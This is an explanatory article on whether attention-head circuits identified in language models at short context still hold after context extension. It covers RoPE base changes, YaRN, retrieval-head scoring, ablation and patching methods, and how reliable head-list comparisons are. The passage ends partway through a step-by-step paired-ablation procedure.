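# Testing whether circuits found at short context survive context extension in language models

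## What context extension changes and what a circuit claim says

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its context window is the longest input it can handle. Training on long inputs takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a model on texts of a few thousand tokens first. Later, in a step called context extension, they change how the model encodes position and, in most cases, train it further on long documents. The model saved just before this step is the base checkpoint, and the model saved after it is the extended checkpoint.

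Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers in this field often trace a behaviour to a small set of parts, called a circuit, using prompts only a sentence or two long. The circuit may not survive context extension. To check, researchers can compare scores for individual parts, repeat the original experiments, or measure how much the model's processing of short text has changed. They can also reuse a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features) or train a crosscoder (a sparse autoencoder fitted to the checkpoints from before and after extension at once). Interpreting the results of any of these methods requires knowing what extension changes and what a circuit claim means.

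### Attention heads and rotary positions

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. For each token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token so far, then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights are how much the head attends to each token, and the head outputs the average of the values using these weights.

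A plain dot product is the same wherever the two tokens stand, so the model needs some encoding of position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) is the common choice. It treats a query or key of d numbers as d/2 pairs, counted from i = 0, and rotates each pair like the hand of a clock. In the formula that Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, work from, pair i turns by

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d) radians per token,

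where b is the RoPE base, 10,000 by default. Query and key both rotate, so only the distance between the two tokens affects the result. When the key stands m tokens behind the query, pair i adds this much to the attention score:

|qᵢ| · |kᵢ| · cos(φᵢ + m·θᵢ)

|qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the two pieces, and φᵢ is the angle between them before rotation. The lengths and φᵢ come from the tokens and the model's learned weights, while the speeds θᵢ come from a constant that a developer can change in one line of code.

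A head with d = 128 has 64 pairs. If b increases from 10,000 to 500,000, the pairs turn as follows over a distance of 1,000 tokens.

| Pair | Turn with b = 10,000 (radians) | Turn with b = 500,000 (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| i = 0 (fastest) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i = 16 | 100 | 37.6 |
| i = 32 (middle) | 10 | 1.41 |
| i = 48 | 1 | 0.053 |
| i = 63 (slowest) | 0.115 | 0.0025 |

The fastest pair does not change, because any base raised to the power zero is 1. The middle pair used to make more than one and a half turns and now makes less than a quarter of a turn.

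A head that attends to the previous token can have φᵢ = −θᵢ, so that the cosine peaks at a distance of exactly one token. Changing the base shifts the peak slightly, but at that distance no pair's angle moves by more than 0.13 radians (about seven degrees), and the cosine stays above 0.99. In theory, the change should barely affect the head.

The change of base is more likely to affect a head that looks far back for matching content. Suppose the head relies on pair 48, with φ close to zero for a good match. At a distance of 3,000 tokens, the old base rotates that pair by 3 radians, so the query and key point in nearly opposite directions and the pair lowers the match's attention score. The new base rotates it by only 0.16 radians, so the pair adds almost its full amount to the score. This could help the head find distant material, but it could also make the head attend to distant tokens that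 used to get little attention, while the rest of the circuit is still set up for the old pattern.

There is good evidence that real heads divide up the pairs in roughly this way. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of each query and key pair in Gemma 7B and reports consistent results in Llama 3.1 8B. Heads with purely positional patterns, such as attending to the previous token, relied on the fastest pairs. Most of the remaining weight was on the slowest pairs, which Barbero and colleagues think carry content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, 2025) tests the division causally. On tasks built to be purely positional or purely about content, performance depended on which rotation speeds the heads could use.

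The division is not strict, though. Barbero and colleagues also describe a head that attends to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token. The head uses fast pairs to detect the apostrophe and, they believe, a slow band to attend to the first token of the text otherwise. Changing the base could disrupt one of these functions while leaving the other intact.

Researchers also disagree about why a larger base helps. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023), an early and influential use of the method, argued that RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens and that slower rotation reduces this effect. Barbero and colleagues show that the decay appears when queries and keys are constant vectors but disappears, on average, when they are random. In their account, slower rotation helps keep the content-matching pairs aligned. If they are right, the effects of extension should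 be concentrated in particular heads rather than spread across all long-range attention, so individual heads are worth checking.

### The usual recipe

Context extension changes the positions so that longer inputs don't produce angles that never occurred in training. With b = 10,000 and a training window of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs in the example never complete a full turn, so longer inputs would rotate them past the range covered in training. Raising b to 500,000 keeps all 18 within that range up to 65,536 tokens, a sixteenfold extension.

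Other extension methods affect different heads. Position interpolation, the method in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), slows every pair by the same factor. A sixteenfold extension therefore makes neighbouring tokens look a sixteenth of a token apart, which is a problem for a previous-token head. YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, adjusts each pair according to how many turns it completes in the original window. With the settings they recommend for the Llama models, pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed, pairs that complete less than one turn slow by the full extension factor, and pairs in between get a blend of the two. In the running example, this leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor and blends 25.

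YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.63 for a sixteenfold extension under its formula for Llama models. This sharpens attention in every head and at every distance, including in heads whose rotations have not changed.

After the position change, developers train the model further. *Instella* (2025), which is close to the worked example, raised the base from 10,000 to 514,640 and trained on 20 billion tokens of mixed long and short text, before a second stage with a still higher base. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and training on about 220 billion tokens at a length of 32,000, then a further stage at 128,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) extended the context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens with YaRN, using 50 billion training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model. It also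 lists token counts for other open models, ranging from under 20 billion to 840 billion.

Context-extension training keeps some short text in the data to protect short-text skills. In a 10-billion-token trial for Olmo 3, a mix with 66% long text lowered performance on a set of short-context benchmarks by 2.5 points, while a mix with 34% lowered it by 0.8. The final recipe used 34% long text.

Context extension recipes differ, so a result from one may not carry over to another. Some models, including Olmo 3, have layers whose heads attend only within a short sliding window, and the Olmo 3 developers applied YaRN only to the layers with full attention. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports the same choice. In such a model, extension may change the rotations of some heads in a circuit and leave those of others unchanged. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports removing RoPE altogether during extension,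 because this scored 85.0 on a long-context benchmark at 64,000 tokens, compared with 76.9 for YaRN.

An extended checkpoint also differs from its base checkpoint in more than position and length, and any of these other differences could change a circuit. It has had billions of tokens of further training, often on a new data mixture and with a falling learning rate. The extended Olmo 3 32B is also an average of three checkpoints from the end of the run.

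### Circuits, ablation and patching

The best-known example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, on the indirect-object task, which uses unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". A simple rule for getting this answer is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

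Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out something like this rule. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to make later heads attend less to "John". The last group, called name movers, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output. A circuit in this sense is a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of parts and their connections, that is responsible for a behaviour.

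Ablation disables part of a model to see what stops working. The crude version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated.

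Activation patching replaces a part's output in one run with its output from another. For example, one can run the model on the Mary and John sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then copy one head's output from the second run into the first. If the preference for "Mary" falls, it depended on that head's original output. One can also copy a head's output from the intact sentence into the run on the altered one, to see how much of the preference returns. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain that removing the original output finds parts that are necessary for a behaviour, while restoring it finds parts that are sufficient to bring the behaviour back to some degree.

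Faithfulness measures how much of the whole model's performance the circuit reproduces on its own. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. Ablating everything outside the circuit reduced this difference by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's value.

Even a circuit with high faithfulness can respond unexpectedly to ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. A head that does a job can therefore look dispensable when other heads can replace it.

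GPT-2 adds position information to its input instead of using RoPE, so this circuit can't be tested by raising the RoPE base. But the circuit includes previous-token heads, and the signal that steers the name movers away from "John" carries more information about John's position than about the name. A similar circuit in a RoPE model would depend on the rotations that context extension changes.

### Four claims in one

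"The circuit still holds after extension" can mean any of four things:

- The same heads: a new search on the extended checkpoint returns the same list.
- The same function: each head still attends to the same kind of token and passes on the same information.
- The same causal importance on short prompts: ablating or patching the heads has about the same effect as before, and the circuit is about as faithful.
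- The same causal importance on long prompts: all of that is also true at the lengths the extension was meant to reach.

None of these guarantees the next. For example, further training could strengthen the backup name movers, so that the model depends less on the original name movers even though they attend and copy exactly as before. Conversely, a search might return the same heads even though one of them now supplies a different signal. Evidence that a head keeps its attention pattern, or keeps a high score as a retrieval head (one that finds a needed passage earlier in the input and copies from it), supports a claim about its function but does not establish its causal importance.

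People are most likely to overlook the gap between short and long prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 perform when the form of the prompt changes but the model stays the same. One automatically discovered circuit scored 0.07 for faithfulness on the two-person prompts used to find it and −0.41 on prompts with filler added. I would not rely heavily on those figures, since 0.07 is already a very low score.

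A circuit found on the filler prompts did better on the two-person prompts (0.33) than on the filler prompts themselves (0.18), so switching prompt types does not hurt performance in both directions. Still, a circuit can fail on longer prompts even when the model has not changed.

Whole-model performance supports the same conclusion. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters, with slightly different architectures, on the same data. They then raised the RoPE base and trained each model on 10 billion tokens at a context length of 64,000. Before extension, the models had very similar scores on short text. Afterwards, their scores on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Even scores on the 8,000-token version of that benchmark, measured before extension, explained only about a third of the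 variation. If short-text scores predict long-text scores this poorly, short-prompt ablations are weak evidence about long prompts.

### A grid of comparisons

Finding out what changed a circuit requires varying the weights, the position settings and the prompt length separately, which gives six test conditions.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old positions (base checkpoint) | The usual home of the original claim | Model mostly broken |
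| Old weights, new positions, no training | Shows the position change alone | Model works in part |
| New weights, new positions (extended checkpoint) | Tests the claim on short text after extension | Tests the claim at the new lengths |

On short prompts, comparing the old weights under the old and new position encodings isolates the effect of the position change. Comparing the old and new weights, both under the new encoding, isolates the effect of training. Comparing the base checkpoint with the extended one gives the combined effect, which shows whether a short-prompt claim still holds but not why it fails if it doesn't. Within the extended checkpoint, running the same task with and without filler isolates the effect of prompt length.

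The training contrast doesn't separate the effect of the long documents from the effect of everything else in the extra training. Separating them would require another model, trained from the base checkpoint on the same number of tokens of short text.

The middle row is easy to test because it needs only a change of settings, and a little evidence already exists. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) applied YaRN without training to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The average attention of a positional head hardly changed, but in a head that matches content, attention to a distant passage shifted substantially. The rotation arithmetic predicts this pattern, but they show only one head of each kind, so their results don't establish how general it is.

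Comparing the base and extended checkpoints on long prompts is a poor test, because the base checkpoint fails almost everywhere past its trained window. *E^2-LLM* (2024) reports perplexity above 1,000 in such runs, where perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is guessing among.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based mainly on Llama 3 8B, for why attention fails beyond the trained window. Within the window, queries and keys form two tight clusters pointing away from each other, so most of their dot products are negative. The first token's key is very short, so its dot product is near zero and therefore higher than the rest. This makes the token a sink, which harmlessly absorbs attention when a head has nothing to retrieve. Beyond the window, the rotations spread the clusters until they overlap. The sink then stops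 working, and heads attend to the wrong tokens by default.

Ablation reveals little about a head's role when the model already fails the task. Removing the head can't make performance much worse, so the head will look unimportant whatever it does. If its attention pattern looks wrong, the cause may be the model's general collapse rather than a change in the circuit. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that context extension created a mechanism that already existed but was hidden by the failure.

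Changing the position encoding without retraining the weights helps only somewhat. Gelberg and colleagues tested a small RoPE model at twice its trained length on three tasks that require finding planted facts. The unmodified model scored zero on all three, and with YaRN and no further training it scored 17.8%, 0.5% and 14.6%. Perplexity stayed steady, but the model behaved much as if the prompt had been cropped to the old window, so fluent output doesn't show that the model is using the distant text.

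It is fairer to test the effect of length within the original context window. If the base checkpoint was trained at 4,096 tokens, one can run the same task at 100 and 4,000 tokens on both the base and extended checkpoints, since both models work at those lengths. Beyond 4,096 tokens, the base checkpoint no longer works well enough to serve as a comparison, so claims about those lengths have to rest on experiments in the extended checkpoint.

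## Comparing attention-head scores before and after extension

The easiest way to check a claim about attention heads is to score every head for a particular role on the base checkpoint, score the heads again on the extended checkpoint, and see whether the same ones score highest. This requires only a record of where each head attends, with no intervention in the model. The best-known comparisons are of retrieval heads, and they are the main evidence for the view that context extension reuses heads the model already had.

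### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced the usual score. It relies on a test known as needle in a haystack. The tester hides a short sentence (the needle), for example one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long unrelated text (the haystack). The tester then asks a question that only the needle answers. While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two things are true:

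- The token the model has just generated occurs in the needle.
- The input position to which the head attends most lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

The retrieval score of head h on one test is

score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens for which the head got credit. A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

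Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, each with its own question and haystack, at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 depths in the text. They averaged each head's score over the tests and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In the models they studied, about 3% to 6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero.

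The scores drop quickly even among the heads that pass. Llama-2-7B-80K is Meta's Llama-2-7B with its context extended from about 4,000 to 80,000 tokens. Its best head scores 0.94 and its tenth-best 0.40, according to the notes to the paper's code, *Retrieval Head* (nightdessert, 2024).

Heads that behave very differently can have the same average score of 0.4. One head might copy four tokens out of ten in every test, while another copies the whole needle in 40% of tests and none of it in the rest. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head is credited with at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1. Whether the others activated depended on the content of the needle.

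The score also depends only on which token gets the most attention. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token of the text, as a sink, and 30% to the right token in the needle. It scores zero, although it may be passing on a good deal of the needle. If further training moves the split to 40% and 50%, the head gets full credit. YaRN's sharpening of attention, by contrast, can't change how the tokens rank for a given set of queries and keys, so a head could pass on much more of the needle than before with no change in its retrieval score.

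### The case that extension keeps the same heads

Wu and colleagues concluded that retrieval heads already exist in models trained on short texts, and that the same heads do the retrieving after context extension. They correlated the scores of all heads between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its 80K version, 0.87 between a Qwen model and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model presumably built from Mistral-7B. It was never above 0.044 between models from different families.

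The correlation of 0.84 is good evidence that the two Llama checkpoints have a lot in common, but the contrast with other model families adds little, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models trained separately could contain the same retrieval mechanism under different head numbers, and the correlation would still be close to zero. A base model trained further on short text alone would be a more demanding comparison.

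The conference version of the paper (2025) calls this correlation Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next, and the difference affects how to interpret it. A Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with high scores. A Pearson value of 0.84 would mean that the old scores account for about 71% of the variation in the new ones, so a few important heads could still have changed a lot. A Spearman correlation compares ranks, so when most heads tie at zero, it mainly reflects whether the same heads have any score at all.

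The correlation matrix includes only one pair of models that differ by context extension. Wu and colleagues also scored extended versions of other models, including Yi-6B-200K, but the general claim about extension is based on one Llama pair and two heat maps that look similar.

It is also unclear how the base was scored. The conference version describes a single procedure for every model, with texts of up to 50,000 tokens, but the base, Llama-2-7B, fails on inputs much longer than 4,096 tokens. If the 20 lengths are evenly spaced, only two of them (1,000 and about 3,600 tokens) fit in its window, which accounts for 60 of the 600 tests. If the failed tests counted as zeros, even a head that copied perfectly whenever the model worked would average about 0.1, and hardly any head in the base could pass the threshold. Yet the paper's heat map shows retrieval heads in the base.

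The likely explanation is a filter on which tests count toward the scores. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) kept only the tests in which the model's answer recovered more than half of the correct words, a rule they attribute to Wu and colleagues. With such a filter, the base model's scores would come almost entirely from short texts, while the extended checkpoint's would come from texts of every length up to 50,000 tokens.

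In one way, this would make the result more impressive, since the heads would have kept their scores despite changes in both weights and length. But it would also make the remaining differences impossible to interpret, because either change could have caused them. Scoring both checkpoints on the same short texts would avoid the problem and should be enough to find the main heads. According to the notes to the code, a limit of 5,000 tokens is still enough to find some of the strongest ones.

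Wu and colleagues also masked the heads, a form of ablation, to test whether they matter. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on the needle test with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered the score of every model in the comparison to below 50. Masking also hurt performance on questions about news articles, where Mistral-7B-Instruct lost 9.2 points with 50 retrieval heads masked and 23.1 points with 100 masked.

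These results are strong, but they all come from models that could already read long inputs: Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K, Mixtral, Mistral-7B-Instruct and, in the appendix, the hybrid model Jamba. Wu and colleagues did not mask any heads in the 4K base model. They therefore compared scores before and after extension but tested causal effects only after it.

### A closer look at one training run

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked attention heads through one extension run at Tencent. Their model, Hunyuan-A13B, has 80 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them per token. They extended its context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by raising the RoPE base from 500,000 to 2 million and training on 200 billion tokens. Three quarters of the data were documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

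Their scoring avoids the difficulty with failed tests. They gave the model the text, the question and the correct answer together, and recorded where each head attended at each answer token. A head can therefore score well even when the model would have answered wrongly without being given the answer.

At each saved checkpoint, Liang and colleagues listed the 30 highest-scoring heads and counted how many were also on the previous list. They also computed the rank correlation between the heads' scores.

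| Training tokens | Heads on both lists | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 of 30 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 of 30 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 of 30 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 of 30 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |

The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Two random lists of 30 heads would share about 0.9 heads on average (30 × 30 / 1,024). An overlap of 24 is far above chance, though nobody would expect a little more training to replace every head on the list.

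The table compares only neighbouring checkpoints, and small changes can add up. The five steps replace 6, 1, 2, 2 and 2 heads, for a total of 13. If every replaced head came from the original list of 30 and none returned, only 17 of the original heads would remain at the end. The true number could be anywhere from 17 to 30, since heads near the cut-off may drop out and come back.

The five step-by-step rank correlations also leave the correlation from start to finish unknown. If each step's changes were unrelated to the earlier ones, it would be roughly the product of the five values, or 0.49. If the small dips in the later steps are mostly measurement noise, it would be closer to 0.73. Liang and colleagues had the checkpoints to settle this by comparing the first and last directly.

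The list of heads changed fastest early in training. The first 20 billion tokens replaced six heads, and the next 180 billion replaced at most seven. The RoPE base also changed in that first step, which slowed the slowest rotations almost fourfold. No checkpoint combines the new base with the old weights, so either the base change or the early training could be responsible. Bertsch and colleagues extended their models with 10 billion tokens, and a run of that size would stop while the list was still changing.

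Liang and colleagues found that the average score of the starting checkpoint's retrieval heads rose during the run, and that more heads passed the 0.1 threshold. They interpret this to mean that extension strengthens existing heads. The rise among the original heads is decent evidence for this, because heads chosen for their high scores tend to score a little lower on a second measurement through regression to the mean, and these scored higher. The growing number of retrieval heads is weaker evidence, because a general rise in scores will push some heads from just below 0.1 to above it, whether or not their role has changed.

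The average score of the original heads also correlated with the model's results on long-context benchmarks after brief fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.90 on RULER question answering and 0.85 on a second benchmark. On a third it was 0.62, which is not statistically significant. High correlations are easy to get with only six checkpoints and two quantities that both rise during training. The study includes no ablations, so it can't show that the stronger heads caused the better results.

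The biggest limitation is that this base model could already read 32,000 tokens, with a RoPE base of 500,000, so the run only shows what happens when a long-context model's window doubles. Liang and colleagues conclude that initial pretraining largely fixes which heads retrieve, but they have no checkpoint from before the model could read 32,000 tokens, and the set of retrieval heads may have changed during that earlier stage. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) provide better evidence about extension from short context. They extended small models from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens and found that nearly all the original retrieval heads were still above the threshold.

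### How repeatable the list of heads is

An overlap of 24 out of 30 is hard to judge without knowing how much the list would change if the model had stayed the same. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) provides some of these baselines, although it is about a different question.

Bayram mainly used a quick version of the retrieval score, which measures how often a head's strongest attention falls on the needle at the point where the answer begins. To see how much this choice mattered, Bayram also scored heads with a stricter test that supplies the answer and tracks each head's attention across all the answer's tokens. The lists of heads from the two methods had a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.47 on OLMo-2-7B and only 0.22 on Qwen2.5-7B. If the lists are of equal length, they share about 64% of their heads in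 the first model and about 36% in the second.

Converting the Hunyuan figures to the same index puts them side by side with Bayram's.

| Comparison | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, same detector, weights stored at 8-bit and 16-bit precision (Bayram) | 0.95 |
| Hunyuan-A13B, 20 to 50 billion tokens (Liang and colleagues) | 0.94 |
| Hunyuan-A13B, first 20 billion tokens (Liang and colleagues) | 0.67 |
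| OLMo-2-7B, two detectors (Bayram) | 0.47 |
| Hunyuan-A13B, start to finish, lowest possible value | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two detectors (Bayram) | 0.22 |

The comparison is rough because the models and list lengths differ, but changing the detector on a fixed model altered the list more than any single stage of the Hunyuan run did. A researcher could easily see a large reorganisation that never took place if they scored the base checkpoint with one detector and compared the result with a published list for the extended checkpoint that was made with a different detector.

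The first row is more encouraging because, with one detector and one set of tests, a small disturbance to the weights barely changed the list. If Hunyuan's scores are equally repeatable, the shift over the first 20 billion tokens is probably real. But Bayram's detector comparison used only 30 test samples of about 1,000 tokens each, so sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement.

The number of retrieval heads is a less reliable measure than the list of them. Bayram scored four models three times each, using different random samples. Llama-2-7B had 42 retrieval heads on the first run, 36 on the second and 33 on the third, although its weights hadn't changed. The counts for the other three models varied less, by 6% to 9%. If a study found 42 heads before extension and 33 after, the drop would therefore be no larger than the variation from sampling alone.

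Retrieval-head counts also change a lot during ordinary pretraining. Bayram scored 45 of OLMo-2's released intermediate checkpoints, spanning 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. The count stayed around 100 for the first 2,000 billion tokens, then climbed to between 300 and 449. At one later checkpoint, it dropped to 112 before recovering. Anyone who used that checkpoint as the "before" or "after" of a comparison would have concluded that about two thirds of the retrieval heads had appeared or vanished.

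Bayram treats the dip as a temporary disturbance and doesn't identify its cause. In other runs, Bayram finds only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in the released OLMo-2-7B, which had another stage of training after these checkpoints. Either that last stage removed most of the heads that passed the threshold, or the counts in the two experiments aren't comparable. Either would be a problem for any study that relies on head counts from two checkpoints. The series comes from a single training run, so head counts may be steadier in other models.

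Some conclusions about retrieval heads can hold even when detectors disagree about which heads are retrieval heads. Bayram's main causal finding, about which rotation speeds retrieval heads depend on, held for heads chosen by either detector in the two models where Bayram tried both. A claim about retrieval heads as a group can be more robust than a claim about a single head, such as head 19 in layer 16, but circuit claims usually name particular heads.

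### Heads that a copying test misses

Detectors may also give different results because they measure different abilities. The retrieval score counts only literal copying, but a model often has to answer in words that the passage doesn't use.

Gema and colleagues built a detector for heads that use relevant text without copying it. In their example, the answer to a question is the name "Yuki", and the relevant clue in the text is "Eiffel Tower". A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and use that information to make the model more likely to output "Yuki". This doesn't count towards the head's retrieval score, because the token it attends to isn't the token the model generates.

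Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, measures the push directly. For each input token, the head's contribution to the answer is

contribution = α · (u · W v)

Here α is the attention weight on the token, v is the token's value vector, W is the matrix that turns the value into the head's output, and u is the direction that raises the model's score for the correct answer token. The method adds up the needle's contributions and subtracts the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. The retrieval score depends only on which token has the largest α.

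The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues then ablated the heads on a benchmark whose questions avoid the wording of the needle, and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads ablated. Ablating the new method's top 50 heads reduced its score to zero, while ablating the top 50 by retrieval score reduced it to 0.292. Simple factual recall and arithmetic remained largely intact under the same ablation, so the heads were not important for every task.

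The new list doesn't completely replace the old one. On a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, ablating the heads with high retrieval scores hurt performance more in three of the six models. Some of the improvement also came from subtracting the rest of the text, since a version that made the same subtraction but used only attention weights did about as well in two models and better in one. The division between copying and paraphrasing isn't strict either. Wu and colleagues give examples in which masking 100 retrieval heads ruins a paraphrase.

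Even so, a stable list of copying heads leaves much of retrieval untested. Gema and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show whether the heads that work from meaning survive context extension. Extension might disrupt these heads more than copying heads, because they depend on how the value and output weights process the passage as well as on finding it. This is a guess, but the retrieval score could not detect such disruption if it occurred.

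Other detectors also produce lists with little overlap. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selects heads by how useful they are for ranking documents. Its top eight heads included none of the needle test's top eight in Llama-3.1 8B and two in Mistral 7B.

Averaging scores across tokens hides changes in which heads are active, even within literal copying. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored heads separately for every generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads on average were copying at any one token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at some point. The Jaccard index between the heads active at a given token and the fixed top 20 was 0.35.

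An index of 0.35 is higher than it sounds, because a set of 13 heads and a set of 20 can't score above 0.65. It corresponds to roughly eight or nine shared heads, so the fixed list covers most of the activity at a typical token, and many other heads are active occasionally. Lin and colleagues also found that masking the heads active at each token did far more damage than masking the same number from the fixed list. Part of that difference comes from the method, which runs the model once, identifies the heads that attend to the token it is about to write, and then removes those heads.

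Lower-scoring heads matter when comparing scores before and after context extension. A head could keep an average score of 0.4 but copy different parts of the needle after extension. A circuit claim about one type of content could also involve heads that rarely copy anything else, and those heads would never reach a top-30 list on either checkpoint.

### From a stable score to a stable function

A head whose retrieval score stays high after extension still finds the passage and attends to the right token at the right moment. In a RoPE model, the score would have dropped if slower rotation had broken the head's ability to match content.

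Further training can change what a head passes on without changing its score. In the formula of Gema and colleagues, it can change v, W or u and leave α the same. The head would then send a weaker signal, or one that later parts of the model use differently. Stable scores are therefore evidence about where heads attend, but they don't show how much the model still depends on those heads.

A changed score is just as ambiguous, because a behaviour can survive a change of heads. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, by Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from company filings. For each task, they ablated the heads that scored highest on it and measured the damage to all eight. The groups of heads that were most damaging to remove differed between models, and one model's results explained only 2% to 15%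 of the variation in another's. The tasks that suffered were more consistent across models, with 18% to 59% explained. Two checkpoints of one model should differ far less than these separately trained models, but the result is still a reason not to treat a new list of heads as proof that the model now does the task in a new way.

Better score comparisons would take little effort. Both checkpoints should read the same texts, short enough for the base model to handle, with the correct answer supplied so that no test drops out. The first checkpoint should be compared directly with the last. Each checkpoint should also be scored on two separate halves of the test texts, to measure how closely its two lists of heads agree. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) does this for models that read images as well as text, and treats that agreement as a ceiling, reporting the overlap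 between lists as a share of it. This method could change how the whole table for the Hunyuan run is read. If the two halves agreed on only 28 of 30 heads at a single checkpoint, the later stages would show no detectable change, and only the six heads replaced in the first 20 billion tokens would remain in question.

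## Repeating ablations and patching on both checkpoints

A head can keep a high retrieval score after context extension while the model comes to depend on it less. To test for this, researchers switch off the same heads in the base and extended checkpoints and compare how much performance drops in each. Wu and colleagues masked heads only in models that could already read long inputs, so their results cover one side of the comparison. Ablating heads in both checkpoints takes little extra code, but several details can produce a wrong answer.

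### A paired ablation, step by step

1. Fix the prompts. They should fit in the base checkpoint's window, and both checkpoints should read exactly the same tokens. Half of the prompts serve to choose the heads, and the other half to measure the damage.
2. Match the heads by layer and index, so that head 7 in layer 12 of one checkpoint is compared with head 7 in layer 12 of the other.
3. Ablate the circuit's heads together in each checkpoint, and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls.
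4. Do the same with many random sets of equal size, drawn from the same layers.
5. Repeat at several lengths, using both checkpoints inside the old window and only the extended checkpoint beyond it.

For checkpoint c and prompt length n, the result is

net effect(c, n) = D_circuit(c, n) − D_random(c, n)

where D is the average fall in log-probability. The unit is the nat, and a fall of 0.7 nats halves the probability of the correct answer. Suppose that ablating the circuit costs 2.0 nats in the base checkpoint and 1.9 in the extended one, while random sets cost 0.1 and 0.8. The raw costs look alike, but the net effect has dropped from 1.9 to 1.1, because the extended checkpoint is easier to damage in general.

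Matching heads by index works because extension starts from the base checkpoint's weights, so each head keeps the same index. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) found this matching effective even after they fine-tuned copies of the same model on different data.

Ablating a head is easy to get wrong because each layer has an output projection, a matrix that mixes the outputs of all its heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared two ways of zeroing a head in GPT-2 small on a word-copying task. The first zeroed the head's output before the projection, and the second zeroed a slice of the layer's output after it, which removes a little of every head. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top-five lists had no head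 in common.

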